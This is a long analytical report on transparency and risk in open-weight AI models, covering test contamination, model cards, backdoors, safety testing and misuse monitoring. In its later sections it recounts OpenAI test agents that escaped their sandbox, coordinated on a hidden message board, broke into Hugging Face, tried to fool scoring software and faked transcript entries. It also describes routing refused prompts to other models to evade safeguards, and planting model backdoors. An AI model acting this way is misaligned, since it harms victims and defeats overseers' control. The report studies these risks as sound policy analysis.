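Some developers compromise by publishing most of their data. Nvidia, for example, withheld part of the data for its Nemotron 3 models because it had no right to redistribute it. Others publish a list of web addresses, but the pages can change or disappear. Either compromise makes a search for test questions less reliable, since the missing text may contain some. Developers who use only data they can publish in full may end up with a weaker model, because high-quality private data improves performance.

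Full openness can also help attackers. They can study the training data to find languages in which the model has had little safety training, where its safeguards tend to be weaker. Someone who knows a developer's filtering rules can write harmful text that gets past them into a future training set. Attackers with the weights can design more effective attacks. Defenders can use the same information, but Zingg and colleagues think attackers currently gain more because nobody has a cheap and reliable way to repair a model.

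Publishing weights creates most of the security risk of a release, and publishing data creates most of the legal risk. Outsiders who search the training data for test questions also need the model's answers, but they can get those from a service that runs the model, without having the weights. A developer could therefore keep its weights secret, publish its data and let outsiders correct its test scores. Zingg and colleagues found no notable developer that does this, and the legal risk is probably one reason.

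A closed developer could also show the data to an auditor in confidence, although the auditor would still have trouble confirming that the weights came from that data. The developer could instead do the search itself and publish the result, as the K2-Horizon team did for its open-source models. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the team searched its training data for runs of eight tokens that matched any of 208 benchmarks, and removed the matching documents for the 18 benchmarks on which it reports scores. At most 0.026% of the documents in any dataset contained a match, although the team hadn't finished removing matches from two datasets when it compiled its figures.

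A customer needs to know what share of the test was in the training data, which can be large even when the copied questions are a tiny part of that data. The Olmo 3 dataset with the copied puzzles has about 169,000 prompts, so one copy of each of the 495 puzzles would make up only 0.3% of it, but those puzzles are half of the benchmark. To let customers judge its scores, a developer should report the share of test questions it found in its training data, and the model's score with and without them.

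## Whether risk information reaches those who build on open models

A firm that builds on an open model often gets it from someone other than the developer. The developer uploads the weights and a model card to a hosting site, most often Hugging Face. Other people download the model, alter it and upload the result under a new name. The firm picks one of these versions and uses it in a product for customers. The developer may have reported honest test scores and listed known weaknesses, but this information helps the firm only if it is passed on at every step.

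According to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*, Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase have confirmed that they run production work on Chinese open-weight models, which cost 60% to 90% less than American alternatives.

### What the developer writes down

Some of the information is missing from the start. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, read the technical reports and model cards of ten popular models. They listed the organisations that had released a foundation model in 2025, took the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face as of 15 October, and chose each one's most downloaded model. They then looked for five safety measures that matter particularly for open weights:

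- filtering harmful material out of the training data
- training the model so that people can't easily remove its safeguards
- testing the model after deliberately tampering with it
- releasing the model in stages
- using tools that trace copies and altered versions

| Model | Developer | Filtering data for safety | Tests after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | A section | No mention |
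| gpt-oss | OpenAI | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Nemotron-Nano | Nvidia | A paragraph | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | A paragraph | No mention |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | One to three sentences | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | One to three sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention |
| EXAONE-Deep | LG | No mention | No mention |
| Llada-8B | GSAI-ML | No mention | No mention |
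| GLM-4.5 | Z.AI | No mention | No mention |

None of the ten developers mentioned the other three measures. Even IBM, which scored 95 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index for the same model, described only its data filtering.

Casper and colleagues recorded how much each developer wrote about its safety measures, not whether those measures worked, and they caution that a developer may have done things it didn't mention. They also left out the separate filtering models that Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia publish to screen a model's inputs and outputs. These filters do little against criminals, who can switch them off, but an honest firm has no reason to do so. The study therefore somewhat understates what these developers offer honest firms.

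The missing tampering tests matter to honest firms too, because even harmless further training can weaken a model's safeguards. If a developer reported how often its model refused dangerous requests before and after training on 1,000 ordinary customer conversations, the firm that wants to train a model on its Spanish cases could estimate how much protection it would lose.

OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biological threats and at hacking, then comparing it with other open and closed models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI delayed the release for extra safety testing and concluded that gpt-oss wasn't "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks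 without presenting comparable tests. OpenAI's work was a good basis for deciding whether to release the model, but a retailer can't use it to predict what ordinary training would do to a customer-service chatbot.

A larger review published by the research institute RAND, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), found a similar shortage among 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. It claims that developers mostly use evaluation methods designed for closed models, and proposes "proportional evaluation" approaches that account for the particular risks of open ones. Only one family met all of the first four approaches, which a demanding standard could explain, but most met none of them, which is harder to explain that way. Casper worked on both papers, so they aren't entirely independent judgements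 of what developers should do.

Casper and colleagues use an example from OpenAI to illustrate that closed models are much easier to correct after release than open ones. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't do the same for the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Developers of open models therefore have more reason to find such faults before release.

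Governments don't ensure that risk information reaches those who build on open models. The EU excuses most open developers from preparing documentation for downstream developers (see the section on disclosure laws). According to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), the US government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models.

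### What the hosting site shows

A firm that finds a model on Hugging Face will probably read its card and little else. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the 500 most-downloaded models on the site as of 11 January 2026. They searched the cards for words from 12 categories of risk, taken from guidance by the US standards agency NIST, and checked whether each model had a licence and an acceptable-use policy.

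Of the 500 models, 498 had a model card and 425 had an explicit licence. The researchers counted 376 cards with safety-specific content, but only 106 models with an acceptable-use policy. The cards mentioned information security risks most often (288 cards), followed by risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (256).

Those two counts are probably too high. The researchers' word list for information security includes "capabilities", and their list for weapons includes every word that begins with "capabilit", so a developer that advertises its model's "coding capabilities" would apparently count as having raised both subjects.

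The researchers also found that a model's downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of risk-related words in its card. The developer's identity mattered much more. Meta and Google used many of these words in their cards, while Alibaba used few in the cards for its Qwen models. When software grouped the cards by the similarity of their whole text, several developers' cards formed distinct clusters.

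Chae and colleagues conclude that how much developers write in model cards depends on their own habits, not on demand from users. If demand had an effect, the most popular models should have the fullest cards. This conclusion seems plausible, because someone who downloads a free file has no contract and little power to press for answers. IBM and Writer have business customers with more of that power, which may explain their high scores in the Index.

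But the study's word counts are crude, which would make a weak link with downloads harder to detect, and all 500 models are popular, so the study offers no comparison with obscure ones. The 500 cards also represent far fewer than 500 separate decisions, because 96 of them are Qwen's and a company presumably reuses text from one model to the next. Such reuse would produce the pattern the researchers found, whatever the company's attitude to disclosure.

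A model card that mentions many risks may still not help a firm building on the model. Chae and colleagues found that developers often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing what they tested, which failures they saw or what conditions make failures more likely. A firm with Spanish-speaking customers can't act on such a warning. It would need something like "The model refused 95 of 100 dangerous requests in English. We did not test it in Spanish."

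Restrictions on use may also fail to reach those who build on a model. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen that covers high-risk uses, but doesn't mention the policy in its model cards or licences, so a firm could read both without learning that Alibaba discourages its planned use. Most Qwen models are also released under Apache 2.0, which permits almost any use, and Chae and colleagues argue that such a licence often overrides a separate policy. A rule against medical use, for instance, is also a warning that the model may not be safe for it, so a firm that never sees the rule misses the warning.

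### What altered versions lose

The people who alter a model may be volunteers, researchers or other companies, and nobody obliges them to pass on what the original developer wrote. Here is an invented example of how a warning can disappear in three steps:

| Version | What its maker did | What its maker wrote in the card |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Trained the model and tested it in English | "Refuses 95% of dangerous requests. Not tested in Spanish." |
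| Spanish version | Trained the original further on Spanish conversations | "Refuses 95% of dangerous requests." |
| Merged version | Averaged the Spanish version's weights with another model's | "Based on the Spanish version." |
| Compressed version | Shrank the merged model to fit on one chip | "A smaller copy of the merged model." |

A firm that downloads the compressed version learns nothing about its safety from the card. If the firm traces the model back one step, it finds the Spanish version but not the other model in the merger. If it goes back two steps, it finds the 95% figure, which nobody has checked since the model changed and which never applied to Spanish. The copied figure may do more damage than no figure, because a manager who sees it may decide no further tests are needed.

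Chae and colleagues call this loss "documentation decay" and identify it as a problem, but they didn't compare the cards of altered models with those of the originals, so their study doesn't show how often it happens. It could happen at many points, since open-weight models are commonly modified and redistributed several times, often in different countries. The changes aren't always minor. Özcan and colleagues write that Hugging Face has thousands of versions of advanced models whose safeguards were deliberately removed. Most carry labels such as "uncensored", but someone who merges one into another model could leave that label out of the new card.

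A model can also inherit traits from another model that wrote its training examples or judged its answers. Chae and colleagues call this "hidden heritage", because developers rarely disclose these influences in a standard way. For example, a model could refuse harmless medical questions in Spanish because of training examples written by another company's model. A firm building on the model would struggle to trace the problem without knowing where those examples came from.

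Researchers are trying to trace which models descend from which. Casper and colleagues describe statistical methods that can do this from the weights alone. Comparing two models takes little computation, but charting all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and the methods so far work poorly on merged models and on models trained on another model's answers. A developer could instead plant a watermark, a hidden signature that identifies a model or its output, but current watermarks can become undetectable after compression, merging or further training.

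News of a flaw discovered after release also has to reach those who build on the model. If a researcher finds a phrase that makes the original model reveal customers' records, models derived from it may have the same weakness. The developer often doesn't know who made those models, and the firms that use them may not know which model they came from.

### A safety card that travels with the model

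Chae and colleagues propose that every open-weight model should come with a safety card, a standard acceptable-use policy and a licence written for models rather than software. On their template for the safety card, the developer lists the models it started from and any others that supplied training examples or feedback, and states whether people or software judged the results. It then describes how the model responded to dangerous requests made directly, in different words, through role-play and by gradual escalation over several turns. The developer also states how many cases it tested and what it left untested. It can tick a box to disclose that it hasn't systematically tested safety across languages, which would alert a firm with Spanish-speaking customers.

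Anyone who alters the model would have to update or replace the card, and could refer to the original card but not copy it word for word. Apache 2.0 requires people who redistribute a work to keep its copyright notice. The researchers' revised version replaces that notice with the model card, so someone who passed on the model without the card would seem to breach the revised licence.

The template leaves out performance figures unrelated to safety, such as the error rate in Spanish, and treats numerical safety tests as optional. The researchers think a model's origins matter more than its scores. That may be true for a regulator tracing a dangerous model, but a firm choosing between two models usually needs both kinds of information.

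The template also has dozens of boxes to fill in. Chae and colleagues accept that compulsory forms can burden people and crowd out more useful information. But they argue that readers of model cards are more skilled than the shoppers who ignore nutrition labels, and that the cards should include only enough detail to alert downstream developers. Still, a volunteer who compresses a model in an evening is unlikely to complete eight sections. In the example above, stating which models the volunteer started from and that nobody has tested the new version would prevent the worst misunderstandings. A hosting site could refuse uploads that lack these two facts.

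The researchers prefer self-regulation, supported by community reporting and by sites that remove models linked to repeated misuse. They warn that governments may impose stricter rules if voluntary measures fail. But their own results give reason to doubt that voluntary measures will work. If how much developers write depends on habit rather than demand, those who write little now have no obvious reason to adopt a longer form. Hosting sites also have limited capacity for enforcement, since Casper and colleagues note that Hugging Face and others already struggle to find and remove models that break their existing rules.

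### What the firm has to check

In October 2026 Microsoft and Nvidia published joint guidance for organisations that run open-weight models on their own machines. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the companies warn that these organisations may have to supply safety controls that a closed model's provider would otherwise handle. Both companies publish open-weight models and signed the July letter supporting such models, so they had little reason to exaggerate the burden.

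They advise a firm to establish where a model came from before studying how it behaves. "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves," they write. They recommend cryptographic signatures. The developer signs the file with a secret key, and the firm uses the matching public key to confirm that it has the same file. If a model has no signature, they advise the firm to record the model's integrity as an open risk.

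The security company ProjectDiscovery recently hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models using a public dataset and a rented chip. When the altered model ran inside a coding tool and its trigger appeared, it leaked the project's credentials. In a separate experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. A firm is unlikely to discover either backdoor by asking the model questions, but a signature check would show that the file was not the developer's original.

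A signature proves less when the firm wants an altered version. The compressed Spanish model in the example legitimately differs from the original, so it can't match the original developer's signature. The volunteer who compressed it could sign it, but this would prove only that the file came from the volunteer. The firm would have to decide whether to trust that person and everyone who had altered the model before them. A signature also doesn't protect the firm from a developer that planted a backdoor itself.

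A model file can be dangerous before the model answers a question. People have often distributed models in a format called Pickle, and opening an untrusted Pickle file can run hidden code on the user's computer. Researchers at the security company F5 Labs warn that a hosting site's scans for malicious files don't guarantee safety.

After confirming the file's origin, the firm has to test the model. Microsoft and Nvidia warn that an alteration can weaken a model's safeguards without making it worse at its tasks. A firm that retrains a model on Spanish cases might see errors fall from 8% to 4% and launch it, unaware that it is now more likely to give dangerous advice.

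The guidance recommends that, after launch, firms watch for new variants of the model, changes on the site that distributes it, new methods of misuse and newly reported flaws. Developers may take a long time to retrain a model and release new weights, so firms should also keep filters, access limits and human oversight that they can adjust quickly.

According to Casper and colleagues, in 2025 neither Microsoft nor Nvidia mentioned tools for tracing a model's origin in the documentation of Phi-4 or Nemotron-Nano. The researchers were looking for methods such as watermarks rather than signed files, and the companies' advice to check signatures came a year later. Customers can follow that advice only if developers provide signatures.

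### Who can run the tests

Supporters of open release can reply that a firm doesn't need all this information from the developer because it can test the model itself. Entrepreneur's opinion article *Nvidia's Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* argues that if a company has tested a model on hundreds of its own documents and holds the weights, no provider can change the model and force it to repeat those tests.

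This is a good answer for ordinary mistakes. The firm with Spanish-speaking customers could compare error rates by checking 300 Spanish cases, the number calculated in an earlier section. At five minutes per case, this would take one person 25 hours. The result would describe the firm's customers better than any figure from the developer could, and it would stay valid until the firm's model or customers changed.

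Safety tests require more skill. Casper and colleagues note that an attack on a model's safeguards through further training may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a small firm could afford to try one. Choosing the attack is harder, because the result depends on the training examples, the number of steps and several technical settings, and a model that resists one attack may not resist another. Researchers haven't agreed on a standard set of attacks. A firm without a specialist could run one test, see the safeguards hold, and wrongly conclude that they would withstand other attacks.

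Cost is an obstacle with the largest models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports figures from Mozilla's September 2026 review of open models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla suggests running it on at least 64 specialised chips. Mozilla calls such models open but says most people who have them can't run them. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top score on a widely used index of ability, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below.

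A firm can instead rent a large open model from a hosting company and run its 300 Spanish cases without buying any chips. But the host has the file, so the firm can't check the signature itself and has to trust the host to run the model it advertises.

Airbnb or Uber can presumably pay specialists to do all this. A retailer with no security staff can't, and even firms that can afford it waste effort by repeating one another's work. If 1,000 firms each spent 25 hours on the same general safety test, they would use 25,000 hours to learn what the developer could have told them after 25. Tests on a firm's own cases don't repeat work in this way, because each firm's cases differ.

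Shared tests could avoid much of the waste. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, a free set of tests and risk-reduction methods developed with Microsoft and others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis uses the two companies' list of risks in a public safety ranking of open and closed models. The ranking tests models on legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, so a firm can see whether a model scores as safe only because it refuses too much. Infosecurity Magazine also reports that Nvidia is expected to acquire Hugging Face. Nvidia would then own the site where most firms get their models, and could require signatures and basic safety facts from everyone who uploads one.

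Gray Swan, the company that tested GPT-6 Astra's resistance to hidden instructions, began publishing results for open and closed models in the same month. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers got hidden instructions past Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL within 15 attempts 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Gray Swan is developing other benchmarks with Nvidia, but it says it pays for its public evaluations and controls the findings, and Nvidia's poor result supports this. Zico Kolter, its chief scientist, says firms that host an open model themselves need to know that it has reasonable safeguards by default.

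Without these figures, a small firm would have to get this kind of warning from the developer or discover the risks itself. A firm whose chatbot reads emails from strangers could rule out Nemotron, or at least keep it away from customer records. But the figures apply only to the versions Gray Swan tested. A firm that trains a model further, or downloads someone else's compressed copy, can't assume that they still hold. A firm without staff who can repeat the tests is safer using the developer's original file and spending the 25 hours on Spanish cases than choosing a stranger's version advertised as better at Spanish.

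## Who can see how a model is used and misused after release

A firm can test a model before launch, but tests don't show what people do with it afterwards. Finding that out requires records of its use, which usually only whoever runs the model can keep.

The operator of a closed model receives each request under an account name. It can store the request, the answer and the time, and compare them with everything else that account has sent. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own machine, their requests never leave that machine. The publisher of the weights learns, at most, that someone downloaded a file, which is why Kapoor and colleagues list a lack of monitoring among the properties of open models.

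| How people use the model | Who can keep records of the requests | What the model's developer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Through the developer's own service | The developer | Accounts, requests and answers |
| Through another company that hosts the model | The host | Whatever the host passes on |
| Through a reseller of the developer's service | The reseller and the developer | Requests and answers, but often not who sent them |
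| On their own machine | The user | Nothing after the download |

The public learns nothing from an operator's usage records until the operator reads them, recognises a problem and reports it. Although closed developers can see far more of how their models are used, they scored only slightly better than open developers on usage data in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index.

### The scientists who used Claude

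Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) describes misuse of its Claude models that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases include fraud, surveillance, hacking and weapons.

Five of the cases involved biology that could support weapons development. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) lists work on the chikungunya virus, bird flu, the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and toxins. The users were working scientists, whom Anthropic did not name. The company said it couldn't assert that they intended harm, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Anthropic presented the cases as evidence of what its models can do, but said they couldn't show that anyone would use that ability to make a weapon.

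In May, Anthropic's software blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make chikungunya spread more easily and evade the immune system. The application described the researchers as civilians, but the work had links to a military research institute. The request came through another company's AI platform, which let its users get around Anthropic's regional restrictions. When Claude refused a prompt, the platform sent it to other models with looser safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down relay networks, but the platform's operator came back under new identities.

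In another case, a researcher studying bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the researcher from using its more capable models, so the researcher did the work with weaker ones.

These cases are good evidence for closed operation. Nobody can tell from one question about a virus whether the person asking wants to make a vaccine or a weapon. Weeks of messages from the same account give a much better idea, but a developer that published its model's weights would have none of them. Anthropic makes this argument itself, and Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* quotes its claim that AI providers will gain a view of threats "that even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack". In one 30-day period, the company found about 35 research efforts that might be cause for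 concern.

An operator can also look for patterns across many users. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and Verizon's annual report on data breaches included some of the results.

But the operator sees only what passes through its own service. Anthropic couldn't see how the other models responded to the refused prompts, so it may not know whether one of them wrote the grant application. Account names can also mislead. In one of the hacking cases, criminals stole a company's keys to AI services and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The operator's records would have first linked the attacks to the company whose keys were stolen.

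Anthropic also decided what to disclose. It shared findings with authorities and other AI companies "where appropriate", but withheld the names of institutions and countries and the specific biological techniques. Publishing the techniques could have helped others try them. Leaving out the countries may have protected scientists who did nothing wrong, but it also means citizens can't ask their government about the military institute.

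Some readers doubted the whole account. The National (2026) quotes a user of X who complained that Anthropic makes claims nobody can verify and that journalists repeat them uncritically. The user is right that the public can't check the claims. Anthropic also had reasons to want to look vigilant. According to WDBO, a Florida radio station, the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and one of its researchers had announced his resignation over safety two days before the report. But Anthropic also disclosed in the report that scientists got dangerous help from Claude, at least from its weaker models. Outsiders would probably never have known this otherwise.

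Monitoring also has drawbacks for honest users. Anthropic banned people even though it couldn't say they meant harm, and a scientist with unpublished results may not want a company reading them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet, but the agents got out. OpenAI had the records of the attack, while Hugging Face suffered the damage. Because the agents were part of OpenAI's own testing, the case shows how well an operator monitors its own machines, not how well it monitors its customers.

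OpenAI gave the fullest account in a technical report on 26 August. Together with Hugging Face's disclosures, it shows who knew what, and when:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet against the rules | Some OpenAI staff |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it | Some OpenAI staff |
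| 5 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal system, and shut the system down. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July | OpenAI's security staff |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected the break-in that week |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | The public, but not whose agents were responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved, and told Hugging Face | Both companies |
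| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public |

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the date as 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI staff. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the attacker had stolen them, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

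Hugging Face could not have identified the model behind the attack alone. *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), Hugging Face's public replay of the attack, draws on about 17,600 actions in the company's logs. From these the company could reconstruct what the attacker did, but not which model the attacker used. In its 16 July announcement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it said the model might have been a hosted one with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight one. If criminals had run the agents on their own machines with downloaded weights, the investigation might have ended there. But OpenAI ran them, so a company with a reputation to protect had the rest of the evidence.

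OpenAI published within a day of making the connection, so most of the delay came from failing to notice it in records the company had held for weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It also says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand that agents had built a message board, although a team had seen it in May. Warnings can fail to reach the people who need them within a single company, as they can between the developer of an open model and the firms that build on it.

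The public learned the rest in stages. OpenAI (2026) first said that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model were responsible. A week later it added that the second model was an internal prototype, never meant for release, and that agents had also used other people's exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. The events of May became public in August. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's incident-reporting rules may not cover the internal model, which carried out most of the breach.

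### What outside investigators could reconstruct

OpenAI let three outsiders examine its records, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

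From these, Wijk and colleagues established that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could fool it, correcting OpenAI's statement in July that its models broke in to get the test's solutions. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Nobody could have learned the motive from the records of the victim, Hugging Face, alone, because its logs recorded the agents' commands but not their reasons.

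Even these records had gaps. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring software would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to fake transcript entries. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all small, obvious experiments. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, the day after agents had gained administrator access to the computers that ran it. The investigators think it unlikely that the agents altered it, but can't rule it out. An operator that relies on logs to check what a model did has to keep them where the model can't reach them.

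The investigators also had too much to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents made mistakes that took a while to catch, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could study. The events in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and OpenAI's handling of the incident were out of scope. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about the text.

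This is far more than the public usually gets from a closed developer, and the investigators were frank about the terms, which makes their findings easier to trust. But the terms did not cover the most important question for accountability: why staff who knew about the agents' behaviour in June let the test continue. Only OpenAI has reported on that. METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes. According to The Decoder, these would examine whether particular training runs had taught the model to misbehave and whether the developer's planned fixes would work, and could take weeks or months.

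Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors its agents' reasoning and tool use more closely. This should help the company notice the next incident sooner, but it would still decide whether to disclose it.

### Why Hugging Face used an open-weight model

Hugging Face also needed AI to analyse its own logs, which were full of real attack commands. The safeguards on closed models blocked the work, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own computers. The company says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

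Another advantage of running GLM-5.2 locally was that neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials in the logs left Hugging Face's computers. The company advises others to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before an attack happens.

Z.AI couldn't see any of this, and Hugging Face needed that privacy. An attacker running GLM-5.2 would have had the same privacy. Hugging Face makes its money from open models, so it has an interest in presenting one as the solution. But it explicitly said that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to its programme of special access for vetted security users, which supports Hugging Face's account of the problem.

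The episode suggests that monitoring for misuse also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Vetting users in advance helps, but the operator then has to decide which hospitals, newspapers and small firms count as legitimate investigators.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI took longer to tell a government about another incident. It learned in August 2026 of access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later.

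An operator needs some time to check a suspicion before it alarms a government, but a government that knows of a possible breach can search its own logs and warn patients while the operator is still checking. The case supports closed operation to the extent that OpenAI had something to report at all. But OpenAI also chose when to share what it knew, which is a reason not to rely on the operator's judgement. A legal deadline, such as the 72 hours in New York's RAISE Act, limits that choice, though reports under the Act go to New York's officials, not to a foreign government.

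### What hosts and download sites could report

The publisher of an open model cannot get all the records that OpenAI had, but other organisations hold some of them. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues suggest collecting information from hosting services and distribution channels.

A host that runs an open-weight model for its customers can see much of what a closed developer sees. It could publish how many customers use each model, roughly what for, how many accounts it has banned and what harm it has heard about. Suppose the twenty pharmacies whose chatbots recommend the same dangerous dose all use one open-weight model. Twelve rent it from the same host, and eight run it themselves. The host could find the mistake at its twelve customers, warn the developer and alert its other customers. It wouldn't know about the other eight pharmacies, though they might hear its warning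 if it were public.

A host would have to read its customers' data to report how they use a model. Some customers choose a host because it promises not to read their data, and they would move to another host or to their own machines if it did. The host could instead publish the number of complaints it receives about each model, since customers send these voluntarily.

Hosts probably see a larger share of the use of the biggest models than of smaller ones, because few people can run the biggest models themselves. That helps with safety, since the most capable models also have the most potential for harm. But a military research institute could buy the chips to run one itself, and anyone who loses an account with one host can use the same model elsewhere without inventing a new identity.

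A download site such as Hugging Face has less information. It can count downloads, but a single download might serve a million people or sit unused on a disk. It can also count versions with their safeguards removed. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face labeled "abliterated", one of the terms for such versions, but the count doesn't show how many people use them or why. Some will belong to researchers who study safeguards.

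A download site can send information more easily than it can gather it. If someone reports a dangerous flaw, the site could notify every account that downloaded the model and put a warning on the model's page. The notice would still miss people who got their copies privately from someone else.

### Incident databases and surveys

Incident databases collect reports of harm from many sources, so they can cover open models on private machines as well as closed ones. Most of their entries come from public information, such as news stories. To work out why an AI agent did something harmful, investigators also need its activity logs, its reasoning, a list of the tools it could use and documentation of the system. The operator of a closed service can supply most of these, but when an open model runs on a private machine, only the user can, and a user who caused the harm has a strong reason to withhold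 them.

Victims can report incidents without the user's help, but they often don't know which model was involved. If Hugging Face had filed a report on 16 July, it would have had to leave the model's name blank. OpenAI identified the model five days later. If the attacker had used an open-weight model privately, it might never have been identified. Counting incidents by model is therefore likely to make closed models look worse than open ones, because the operators of closed models can identify them. Comparisons between the two should consider how many reports have no model listed.

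Surveys reach people who use open models privately and are willing to say so. Cybernews reports a Capgemini survey in which nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more of the cheaper open-weight models over the next year. Some firms also disclose their use voluntarily. For example, Revolut, a European digital bank, said it had moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models.

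These figures show where open models are spreading, but not how well they work or whom they harm. Surveys could cover that too. If 100 firms that use the same model for customer service reported their error rates by language and the number of cases they had checked, the developer could learn, for example, that the model performs badly in Spanish, without seeing any customer's messages. But criminals won't answer a survey, and firms that have never checked their Spanish cases have nothing to report.
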